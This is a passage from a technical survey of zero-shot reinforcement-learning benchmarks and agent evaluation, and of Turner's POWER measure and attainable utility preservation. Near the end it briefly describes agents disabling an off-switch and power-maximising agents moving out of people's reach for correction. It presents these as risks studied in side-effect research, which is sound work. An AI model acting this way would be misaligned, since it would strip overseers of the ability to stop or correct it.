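The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (*URLB*; Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) has 12 tasks, four each for a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. Each agent trained for two million steps without a reward and then had 100,000 steps of fine-tuning on each task. A score of 100% meant matching an agent that had trained on the task for two million steps.

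None of the eight methods came close to 100% on most tasks, and the best reached 40–70%. Skill-discovery methods lagged behind methods that seek novelty or varied states, and never had the best average score on any task. When agents could observe joint positions and velocities directly, fine-tuning a network with random weights worked about as well as fine-tuning most of the pretrained ones. In 9 of 18 experiments, performance stayed flat or fell as pretraining went on.

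Scores have risen since then. The method in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) came close to the best possible performance using only camera images, and the skill-discovery method in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* reached an average of 76% without images. But according to the 2022 paper, the environment is almost identical in pretraining and fine-tuning, which makes the benchmark easier for agents that learn a model of it. URLB also allows fine-tuning, so it tests initializations rather than zero-shot agents.

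Touati and colleagues also point out that the agents in some skill-discovery results received a signal when an episode ended. In some environments this signal is closely related to the later task, for example when an episode ends because the robot falls. Without the signal, performance drops sharply. A tester should therefore check what information reached the agent during supposedly reward-free training.

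In their own 2023 comparison, Touati and colleagues allowed no fine-tuning. They tested FB and ten kinds of successor features on 13 tasks in four environments, with up to three datasets per method and ten random seeds. The agents received 10,000 labelled states for each task, or just the goal state in the maze. FB averaged 81% of the return of a TD3 agent trained on the same data with the task's reward, and 85% on the data from RND. The next best method, at 74%, used Laplacian features, which change as little as possible from one state to the next.

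The table gives average scores out of 1,000 for one of the datasets, but scores vary widely between environments. The latent-dynamics baseline learns features that it can use to predict the features of the next state.

| Features | Maze | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11 | 229 | 413 | 695 |
| Latent dynamics | 10 | 596 | 209 | 544 |
| Laplacian | 432 | 506 | 564 | 674 |
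| FB | 410 | 600 | 583 | 690 |

On the quadruped, random features did as well as FB, so with this dataset those four tasks are a poor test of a learned representation's quality. The latent-dynamics baseline matched FB on the walker but failed in the maze. Touati and colleagues suggest that the maze's coordinates already describe the state well, so such methods may learn little beyond them. A reward that is linear in the coordinates increases toward one edge of the maze, so it can't direct the agent to a goal in the middle. All four environments were deterministic, and Touati and colleagues caution that the ranking may differ in stochastic ones.

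### Humanoids and other recent systems

In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues introduced Meta Motivo, an FB agent that controls a simulated human body. They tested it on 45 rewards, 50 target poses and 990 recorded movements that it had not trained on. For each reward, they trained a separate TD3 agent from scratch five times and used the best result as the reference. Meta Motivo averaged 61% of the reference return, and a larger version with 288 million parameters reached 72%. The original version followed 83% of the new movements and reached the target pose in 48% of attempts, compared with 98% for TD3 agents trained on each pose.

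The next table breaks down the 61% by type of reward. The last column shows results for MPPI, a planner that tries many action sequences, keeps the best ones and searches near them. In this test, MPPI could use the true simulator.

| Type of reward | Number of rewards | Meta Motivo | MPPI with true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 2 | 89% | 82% |
| Moving upright | 8 | 87% | 102% |
| Poses on the ground | 6 | 71% | 88% |
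| Standing or moving low | 4 | 67% | 100% |
| Raising the arms | 9 | 57% | 36% |
| Crawling | 8 | 48% | 54% |
| Rotating | 6 | 40% | 85% |
| Jumping | 1 | 38% | 74% |
| Handstand | 1 | 16% | 1% |

Meta Motivo trained without task rewards, but 29 hours of motion-capture recordings of people guided its training in three ways. A discriminator rewarded the agent for moving as people do. The agent practised on task vectors, 60% of which were computed from the recordings. It also started 80% of its training episodes in a recorded pose, so it didn't have to discover how to reach those poses. Tirinzoni and colleagues acknowledge that it struggles with tasks far from the recordings, such as movements on the ground.

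The recordings also make the agent's movements look more human, which return doesn't measure. Fifty people compared videos of Meta Motivo and TD3 on the same rewards. They judged that the two agents carried out the tasks about equally often, but that Meta Motivo was more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. Most people who ask a humanoid to walk forward would probably prefer a natural gait, even though the reward doesn't specify one.

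Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, applied this approach to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. The agent trained in simulation with 40 long motion-capture recordings. The real robot could then follow dances, hold poses and respond to rewards for its speed and the heights of its pelvis and wrists, though these tests were unscored demonstrations. In simulation, Li and colleagues compared the agent with an idealized version that had complete information about its body and trained under fixed physical conditions. The version for the real robot got 26% less return on rewards, but its errors were only 2% larger when following movements and 11% larger when reaching poses. Because this compares two versions of the same agent, the figures don't show how close the robot's version comes to an agent trained for each task.

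Most other recent systems use no motion capture. *TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) extends latent-dynamics prediction from the next step to the long run. Its predictor estimates the successor features of each task vector's policy. A separate encoder for the agent's current state can keep details that matter for control, such as joint positions, while the task features capture what rewards might depend on. On 65 tasks and 13 datasets, TD-JEPA matched or beat the leading zero-shot methods, especially with camera images. Even in theory, though, its policies are optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of the task features. A lead over other zero-shot methods also doesn't show how far they all are from a specialist.

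In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) instead test how many distinct good behaviors a pretrained agent contains. Quality-diversity methods divide behavior into cells, for example by how a walking robot uses its feet, and look for the best policy in each cell. Bendib and colleagues ran this search over the task vectors of frozen FB and TD-JEPA agents. On 18 tasks in four environments, searching task vectors worked better than searching network weights, which produced almost nothing on the hardest tasks.

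This shows that the agents contain varied and useful policies, but not that they would pick the right one for a new reward. Each search used 200,000 trial episodes and had access to the task's score throughout. Quality-diversity scores also stopped improving early in pretraining, well before zero-shot performance did, so a high score can't replace a zero-shot test.

### What an average over chosen tasks leaves out

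Meta Motivo's 61% depends heavily on which rewards the researchers included. If they had tested only standing and upright movement, the same agent would have scored 87%. With only crawling, rotating, jumping and handstands, it would have scored 42%. Individual rewards ranged from 1% for one rotation to 132% for one way of crawling. (One-step FB's average improvement over FB similarly owed much to a single robot.)

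Hand-picked tasks also tend to be ones that people can easily name, such as walking or standing. People who collect training data think of the same tasks as people who design tests, so the data and the test may favor the same behavior. Tuning can add to this bias. Touati and colleagues limited the problem by tuning their settings on the walker with one dataset and reusing nearly all of those settings elsewhere.

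Drawing rewards at random avoids hand-picking, but the result applies only to the distribution they came from. If an agent does well on all of 45 independent draws, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 6.4% of that distribution. Lowering this bound to 1% takes 299 draws without a failure. No number of draws can guarantee success on every reward, because the agent can fail completely on rewards that the distribution almost never produces.

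### A test protocol

The developer should say whether the claim concerns every reward, a linear family of rewards or an average over rewards, and an average requires a stated distribution. The developer should also give the range of rewards, the starting states and the amount of help the agent gets after pretraining. Tests of a claim about a linear family must include negative as well as positive weights. Tests can refute a claim about every reward, but outside small environments they can't prove it on their own.

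After the developer has frozen the agent, the tester draws new rewards from a published prior. The tester trains a reference agent for each reward and reports the average and worst-case regret. The tester should also run inference several times per reward, with different labelled states, because Li and colleagues found that repeated inference gave different policies, and that a few of those for standing still were very poor.

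A tester can search for the reward on which the agent has the highest regret. If the task vector has too few dimensions, some rewards have a task vector of zero. The tester can construct one by fitting any reward with the agent's features and keeping the part they don't fit. Nobody would ask for some of these rewards, so the tester should also start from realistic rewards and change them step by step to increase the regret.

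Training a new reference agent for every candidate reward would be slow. Because return is linear in the reward, the tester can instead run a few thousand of the agent's own policies once, record the states they visit, and use those records to estimate each policy's return under any later reward. If one of these policies has a higher return than the policy the agent picks for that reward, the agent's regret is at least the difference.

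This shortcut can miss failures. In the three-room example, the agent with the features "in A" and "in B" takes action 2 when the reward is 0.5 in B and 1 in C. A tester with recordings of action 4 would find the regret of 0.2, but one with recordings of only the first three actions would find no regret. So the tester still has to train reference agents for the rewards that look worst and for some of the others.

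*Varying the data and the dimension.* The developer retrains the agent on a tenth of the data, and again on data that lacks one kind of behavior. ExORL showed that the choice of data can matter more than the choice of algorithm, so a claim based on one dataset may not apply to another. The reference agent should be free to explore in these tests, or the percentages may hide the damage. The developer should also retrain with half as many dimensions and with twice as many, increasing the number of labels with the dimension because agents with more features may need more labels.

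One test is to rescale and shift the reward. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, shouldn't make the agent's behavior worse, as long as the agent can't end an episode early. This holds for an exact FB representation with the standard formula z = E[r·B]. But Tirinzoni and colleagues found that Meta Motivo worked better with a formula that also weights each state by exp(10r), which makes the highest rewards count for much more.

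The next table shows both formulas applied to an exact representation of the three rooms. The policies rank in the same order under all three sets of rewards, and action 4 is always best.

| Rewards in A, B, C | Standard formula | Weighted formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | Action 4 | Action 3 |
| 0, 0.05, 0.1 | Action 4 | Action 4 |
| −2, −1.5, −1 | Action 4 | Action 1 |

In the last row, the weighted formula sends the agent to the worst room. When rewards are negative, the exponential gives the worst states almost no weight, so they look harmless. Meta Motivo's test rewards were all between 0 and 1, so this problem can't show up in its scores.

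One test compares the zero-shot agent with a planner that uses a model learned from the same data. Planning is slower but doesn't require the agent to compress every reward into a task vector. If the planner does better, the zero-shot agent has failed to use information that the data contained.

If the planner does worse, the cause may be the learned model. On nine standing and walking rewards, MPPI with a learned model got 3% of TD3's return. MPPI did about as well as TD3 on the same rewards when it used the true simulator, so the search was good enough. Diffuser, a planner that favors action sequences resembling its data, averaged 33% across all 45 rewards.

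The tester should also report computing time. Meta Motivo took about 12 seconds to infer a task vector and run an episode. MPPI with the true simulator took at least 30 minutes per episode, and Diffuser took about five hours.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

A low score doesn't show which step went wrong. Hu and colleagues traced low scores to exploration that produced data with too little variety. A penalty for unnatural movement made the data even less varied, and they suspect the penalty favored standing still.

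In another case, the agent already had a suitable policy but didn't select it. The BFM-Zero robot, standing on one leg with a 4 kg weight attached to its body, lost its balance within five seconds. A search found another task vector that kept it balanced for more than 15 seconds, without any change to the network.

The signs below suggest where to look first:

| Sign | Step to check |
|---|---|
| A reference agent limited to the same data also does badly | Data collection |
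| New data become less varied during training | Exploration |
| Predicted returns are far above actual returns | Data coverage and the handling of rare actions |
| Returns rise when the agent has more dimensions | Size of the representation |
| Rewards that call for different behavior get nearly the same task vector | Choice of features |
| The agent does well on familiar kinds of reward and badly on others | Practice rewards, including any expert recordings |
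| Another of the agent's policies beats the one it picked | Task inference |
| Different labelled states lead to very different returns | Number and mix of labels |
| Rescaling or shifting the reward makes behavior worse | Inference formula |
| A planner with the same data does better | Representation or policy training |
| Performance drops after a small physical change | Match between training and test environments |

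## Readiness as a measure of power

An agent's average return over many rewards can also measure its power. On one prominent philosophical view, power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and Turner and colleagues turn this idea into a formula for the power an agent has in each state of an environment. Their formula assumes that the agent acts optimally for every reward. Replacing the optimal agent with a pretrained one gives a measure of the pretrained agent's readiness.

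### The definition of POWER

The POWER of a state s is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − r(s)],

where V\*(s) is the highest value any policy can achieve from s under the reward r, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of rewards. The rewards depend only on the state.

The formula subtracts r(s) because the agent is already in s and gets that reward whatever it does. The factor in front divides the result by γ/(1 − γ), the sum of the discounted visits to all later states, which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. This gives an average reward per step, so POWER lies between 0 and 1 if rewards do.

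Turner and colleagues compute POWER for three states in a small environment. Each state has an independent reward, spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| What the agent can do from the state | POWER | At γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Only stay | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| Stay, or alternate between the state and a neighbor | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.588 |
| Stay, or move to a neighbor and stay there | 2/3 | 0.667 |

The 2/3 is the average of the higher of two random rewards. In the second row, the agent can't stay in the neighboring state, so it collects a higher reward there only every other step.

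POWER can't exceed the average of the highest reward in the environment. A state reaches this limit if the agent can go from it to any state in one step and stay there.

### What the agent can really attain

Turner and colleagues raise an objection to their own definition. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so by this measure a person choosing a ticket has the power to win. This seems wrong, and it happens because POWER includes policies nobody could find.

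Their answer is to describe a limited agent by a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, informally the best one the agent knows about. A pretrained agent is such a function, whether it computes a task vector, searches stored policies or plans with a learned model. Its attained power is

((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V^π(s) − r(s)],

where π is the policy it produces for r.

In their example, an agent has far more actions than it could ever try. Half of them lead left, where it can easily reach either of two end states. The other half lead right, where one action reaches a third end state, one reaches a fourth and all the rest reach a fifth. With the same random rewards and γ close to 1, the right side has a POWER of 0.75 and the left side 0.667. But an agent that hasn't found the two rare actions attains only 0.5 on the right, so it does better going left. From the starting state, its attained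 power is 0.5 while it acts at random, 0.75 once it knows everything except the rare actions, and 0.833 when it knows those too.

The three-room example separates what a state permits from what an agent can exploit. Suppose the rewards in A, B and C are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent already inside a room has a POWER of 0.500. For an agent in the hub, POWER is the average return of the best action, whatever the discount factor:

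| Agent in the hub | Average when C has the highest reward | Average over all rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Features for A and B only | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| The three mutual-information skills | 0.594 | 0.698 |
| All four actions (POWER) | 0.615 | 0.705 |
| If it could reach any room at will | 0.750 | 0.750 |

The rows differ only when C has the highest reward, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise the agent goes straight to the best room and collects 0.75 on average.

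The gap between 0.750 and 0.705 comes from the environment, where no action is certain to reach C, so training cannot close it. The gaps below 0.705 come from the agent, and better pretraining or task inference can close them. For example, subtracting 0.5 from every reward before the fit, as described earlier, raises the two-feature agent's attained power from 0.667 to 0.686.

### From a guarantee for every reward to a bound on power

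Subtracting attained power from POWER cancels the current reward and leaves

POWER − attained power = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[regret].

A regret of at most ε for every reward therefore keeps attained power within (1 − γ)ε/γ of POWER. For FB representations, where ε instead denotes the error in the representation, regret is at most 3ε/(1 − γ) for rewards of at most 1. The factor 1 − γ cancels, so the gap between attained power and POWER is at most 3ε/γ. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this gap is at most about 0.03.

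The exploration guarantees use episodes of H steps without discounting. Dividing ε by the H − 1 steps after the first gives a similar bound, so with ε = 0.1 and H = 10, the gap is at most 0.011. This bound, like the guarantees, covers only the states where episodes start.

The converse fails, as it did for average regret. The three skills lose only 0.007 on average, but 0.2 when the reward is 0.5 in B and 1 in C. Action 4 is the best choice for about 14% of the random rewards, and on those the skills lose 0.05 on average. If each reward is instead 1 in a single room, with every room equally likely, the skills attain the full POWER of 0.833, even though they would still lose 0.2 on the reward in B and C.

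A small average regret limits how common large regrets are. Since regret is never negative, an average of 0.007 means that regret can be 0.1 or more for at most 7% of rewards.

The converse does hold if the gap is small under every distribution of rewards, since one of those distributions puts all its probability on the agent's worst reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves an equivalence of this kind for a single policy and rescaled regret. Being ready for every reward therefore amounts to attaining nearly all the available POWER under every distribution.

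A tester can estimate attained power by averaging the agent's returns over random rewards. Turner's sampling bound for POWER uses an inequality that also applies here. For rewards between 0 and 1, about 18,400 draws are enough to be 95% confident that the error is below 0.01. With 45 draws, the number of rewards in Meta Motivo's test, the same bound gives only ±0.20.

### Preserving attainable utility

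The attainable utility of a reward is the highest value of that reward the agent could achieve from its current situation. POWER is an average of attainable utilities, apart from the subtraction and scaling in its definition. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) uses attainable utilities individually to limit the damage an agent does while pursuing a badly specified reward. For instance, a factory robot that breaks equipment becomes worse at nearly every task involving that equipment, probably including the one its designers meant to give it.

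Attainable utility preservation (AUP) therefore subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward:

r_AUP(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Each Qᵢ is the optimal Q-value for one of several auxiliary rewards, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The auxiliary rewards can be random, and in Turner's grid worlds five of them were enough to produce cautious behavior. In one of these worlds, an ordinary agent pushed a crate irreversibly into a corner on its way to a goal, while the AUP agent reached the goal without doing so. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) found that in larger environments a single random auxiliary reward helped the agent avoid many side effects.

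The penalty uses absolute values, so it applies to increases in attainable utility as well as decreases. A version that penalized only decreases failed a test in which the agent could disable its off-switch, because avoiding shutdown doesn't reduce what the agent can achieve.

AUP can also penalize an action that leaves POWER unchanged. Turner proves that the average change in attainable utilities is at least as large as the change in their average, and it can be much larger. For example, rooms A and B both have a POWER of 0.5. But if doing nothing would take the agent to A and it goes to B instead, its attainable utility per step changes by 1/3 on average. B is better for some rewards and worse for others, and these differences cancel out in POWER.

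Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, connect this to an agent that must act before it knows its reward. Suppose a person reveals the true reward at step t, and the agent acts optimally from then on. Its expected return, multiplied by 1 − γ, is

(1 − γ) Σ γⁱ E[r̄(sᵢ)] + γᵗ⁺¹ E[POWER(sₜ)],

where r̄ is the average of all possible rewards and the sum runs from step 0 to step t. While it waits, the agent has to trade off average reward now against POWER at the moment of the reveal. For a pretrained agent, attained power takes the place of POWER in the second term.

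In the three rooms with γ = 0.9 and uniform rewards, an agent can expect 0.634 from the later steps if it learns the reward while still in the hub, but only 0.45 if it learns the reward a step later, after entering a room.

The paper tests AUP against this standard. After the agent acted for ten steps, the researchers scored how well it could still do on each of 1,000 random rewards. In the crate world, the AUP agent beat an ordinary agent on 780 of them. In a second world, where the side effect was bumping into a person, it did better on only 493, and the researchers don't know why the results differ. They also warn that it may be unwise to have an agent maximize its own POWER, because it could, for example, move too far away for people to correct it easily.

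### POWER and empowerment

Empowerment is an older measure of control. It is the capacity of the channel from actions to states, meaning the maximum mutual information between the agent's next n actions and the state it ends up in. In a deterministic environment, it equals the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. Empowerment has the advantage of not requiring a distribution of rewards, but its value depends on the choice of n.

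In the three-room hub, empowerment over one step is the 0.811 nats that the mutual-information skills achieve. Those skills don't include action 4, so removing that action leaves empowerment unchanged:

| Situation | POWER | Empowerment in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a room | 0.500 | 0 |
| Hub with actions 1 and 2 | 0.667 | 0.693 |
| Hub with actions 1, 2 and 3 | 0.698 | 0.811 |
| Hub with all four actions | 0.705 | 0.811 |
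| Any room reachable at will | 0.750 | 1.099 |

Action 4 adds no empowerment, but it still adds POWER because it is the best choice for some rewards.

Turner and colleagues describe other differences between empowerment and POWER. In one environment, a state's empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it doesn't converge as n grows, whereas POWER always has a limit as γ approaches 1. The measures can also differ when an agent makes choices at different times. In a simple version, an agent passes through one of two intermediate rooms and then stays in one of two final rooms. If each intermediate room leads to only one final room, the first choice determines the final room. If each leads to both, the agent can choose again. Two rooms are reachable at each step either way, so empowerment is the same in both cases for every n. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is 0.617 in the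 first case and 0.667 in the second.

They concede that a different definition of empowerment could handle such cases, perhaps one based on whole trajectories instead of single future states. Turner conjectures that empowerment gives a lower bound on POWER in deterministic environments with a state the agent can't leave. The idea is that an agent that can choose among k states at some step can collect at least the highest of their k rewards at that step.

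### What the number depends on

POWER depends on the distribution of rewards. If only C ever has a reward, C has a POWER of 1 and the hub has 0.5, although an agent in C has no choices left. If all three rooms always have the same reward, being able to choose between them doesn't increase POWER.

Turner and colleagues reply with a symmetry argument. If the rewards of A and C are exchanged in the first case, the hub has a POWER of 1 and C has 0. More generally, one state may offer a copy of all of another's useful options, possibly with different destinations. Then for every distribution that gives the second state more POWER, exchanging destinations produces one that gives the first state more. So at least as many rearrangements of any distribution favor the first state as favor the second. But this count weights every rearrangement equally, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers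 are more likely to specify some rewards than others. Irregular randomness in the environment can also break the symmetry.

A result in Turner's thesis is more directly useful to someone who has already stated a reward prior. With rewards between 0 and 1, moving 5% of the probability to other rewards changes POWER by at most 0.05, so a slightly wrong prior still gives nearly the right POWER. The POWER of a mixture of priors is the weighted average of their POWERs. Under the prior suggested earlier for the three rooms, half single goals and half independent uniform rewards, the hub's POWER is 0.769, and the three skills attain 0.766.

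Which of two states has more POWER can depend on the discount factor γ. Suppose one state leads to any of three rooms, all of which lead to the same dead end, and another leads to two rooms where the agent can stay. With rewards drawn uniformly from [0, 1], the first state has a POWER of 0.75 − 0.25γ and the second 0.667, so the first has more only if γ is below 1/3. As γ approaches 1, the ranking of states stops changing, but it may also become uninformative. Turner proves that if every state can reach every other, they all have the same POWER at γ = 1, because travel time no longer counts. An engineer who wants to know which robot positions are convenient has to use a smaller γ.

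*The scale of rewards.* Multiplying every reward by m > 0 and adding b turns POWER into m · POWER + b, so comparisons between states don't change. Rescaling only some of the rewards can change them. If the goal is a single room, with each room equally likely, the hub has a POWER of 0.833 and C has 0.333. Raising the reward for the goal in C from 1 to 10 increases these to 2.33 and 3.33, so C overtakes the hub even though the best policy for each goal hasn't changed. Attained power is also sensitive to scale, so an agent can look ready because it does well on a few rewards with large values.

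Turner's thesis defines proportional regret, which avoids this. It divides the regret for each reward by the difference between the best and worst returns any policy could get. For a reward of 0.5 in B and 1 in C, the three skills have a proportional regret of 0.2/0.7, or 29%, whatever units the user states the reward in. For any single policy, the proportional regrets for a reward and its negative add up to 1, provided that the agent's choices affect the return. An agent that runs the same policy whatever the user asks for must therefore have a proportional regret of at least 1/2 on one of the two.
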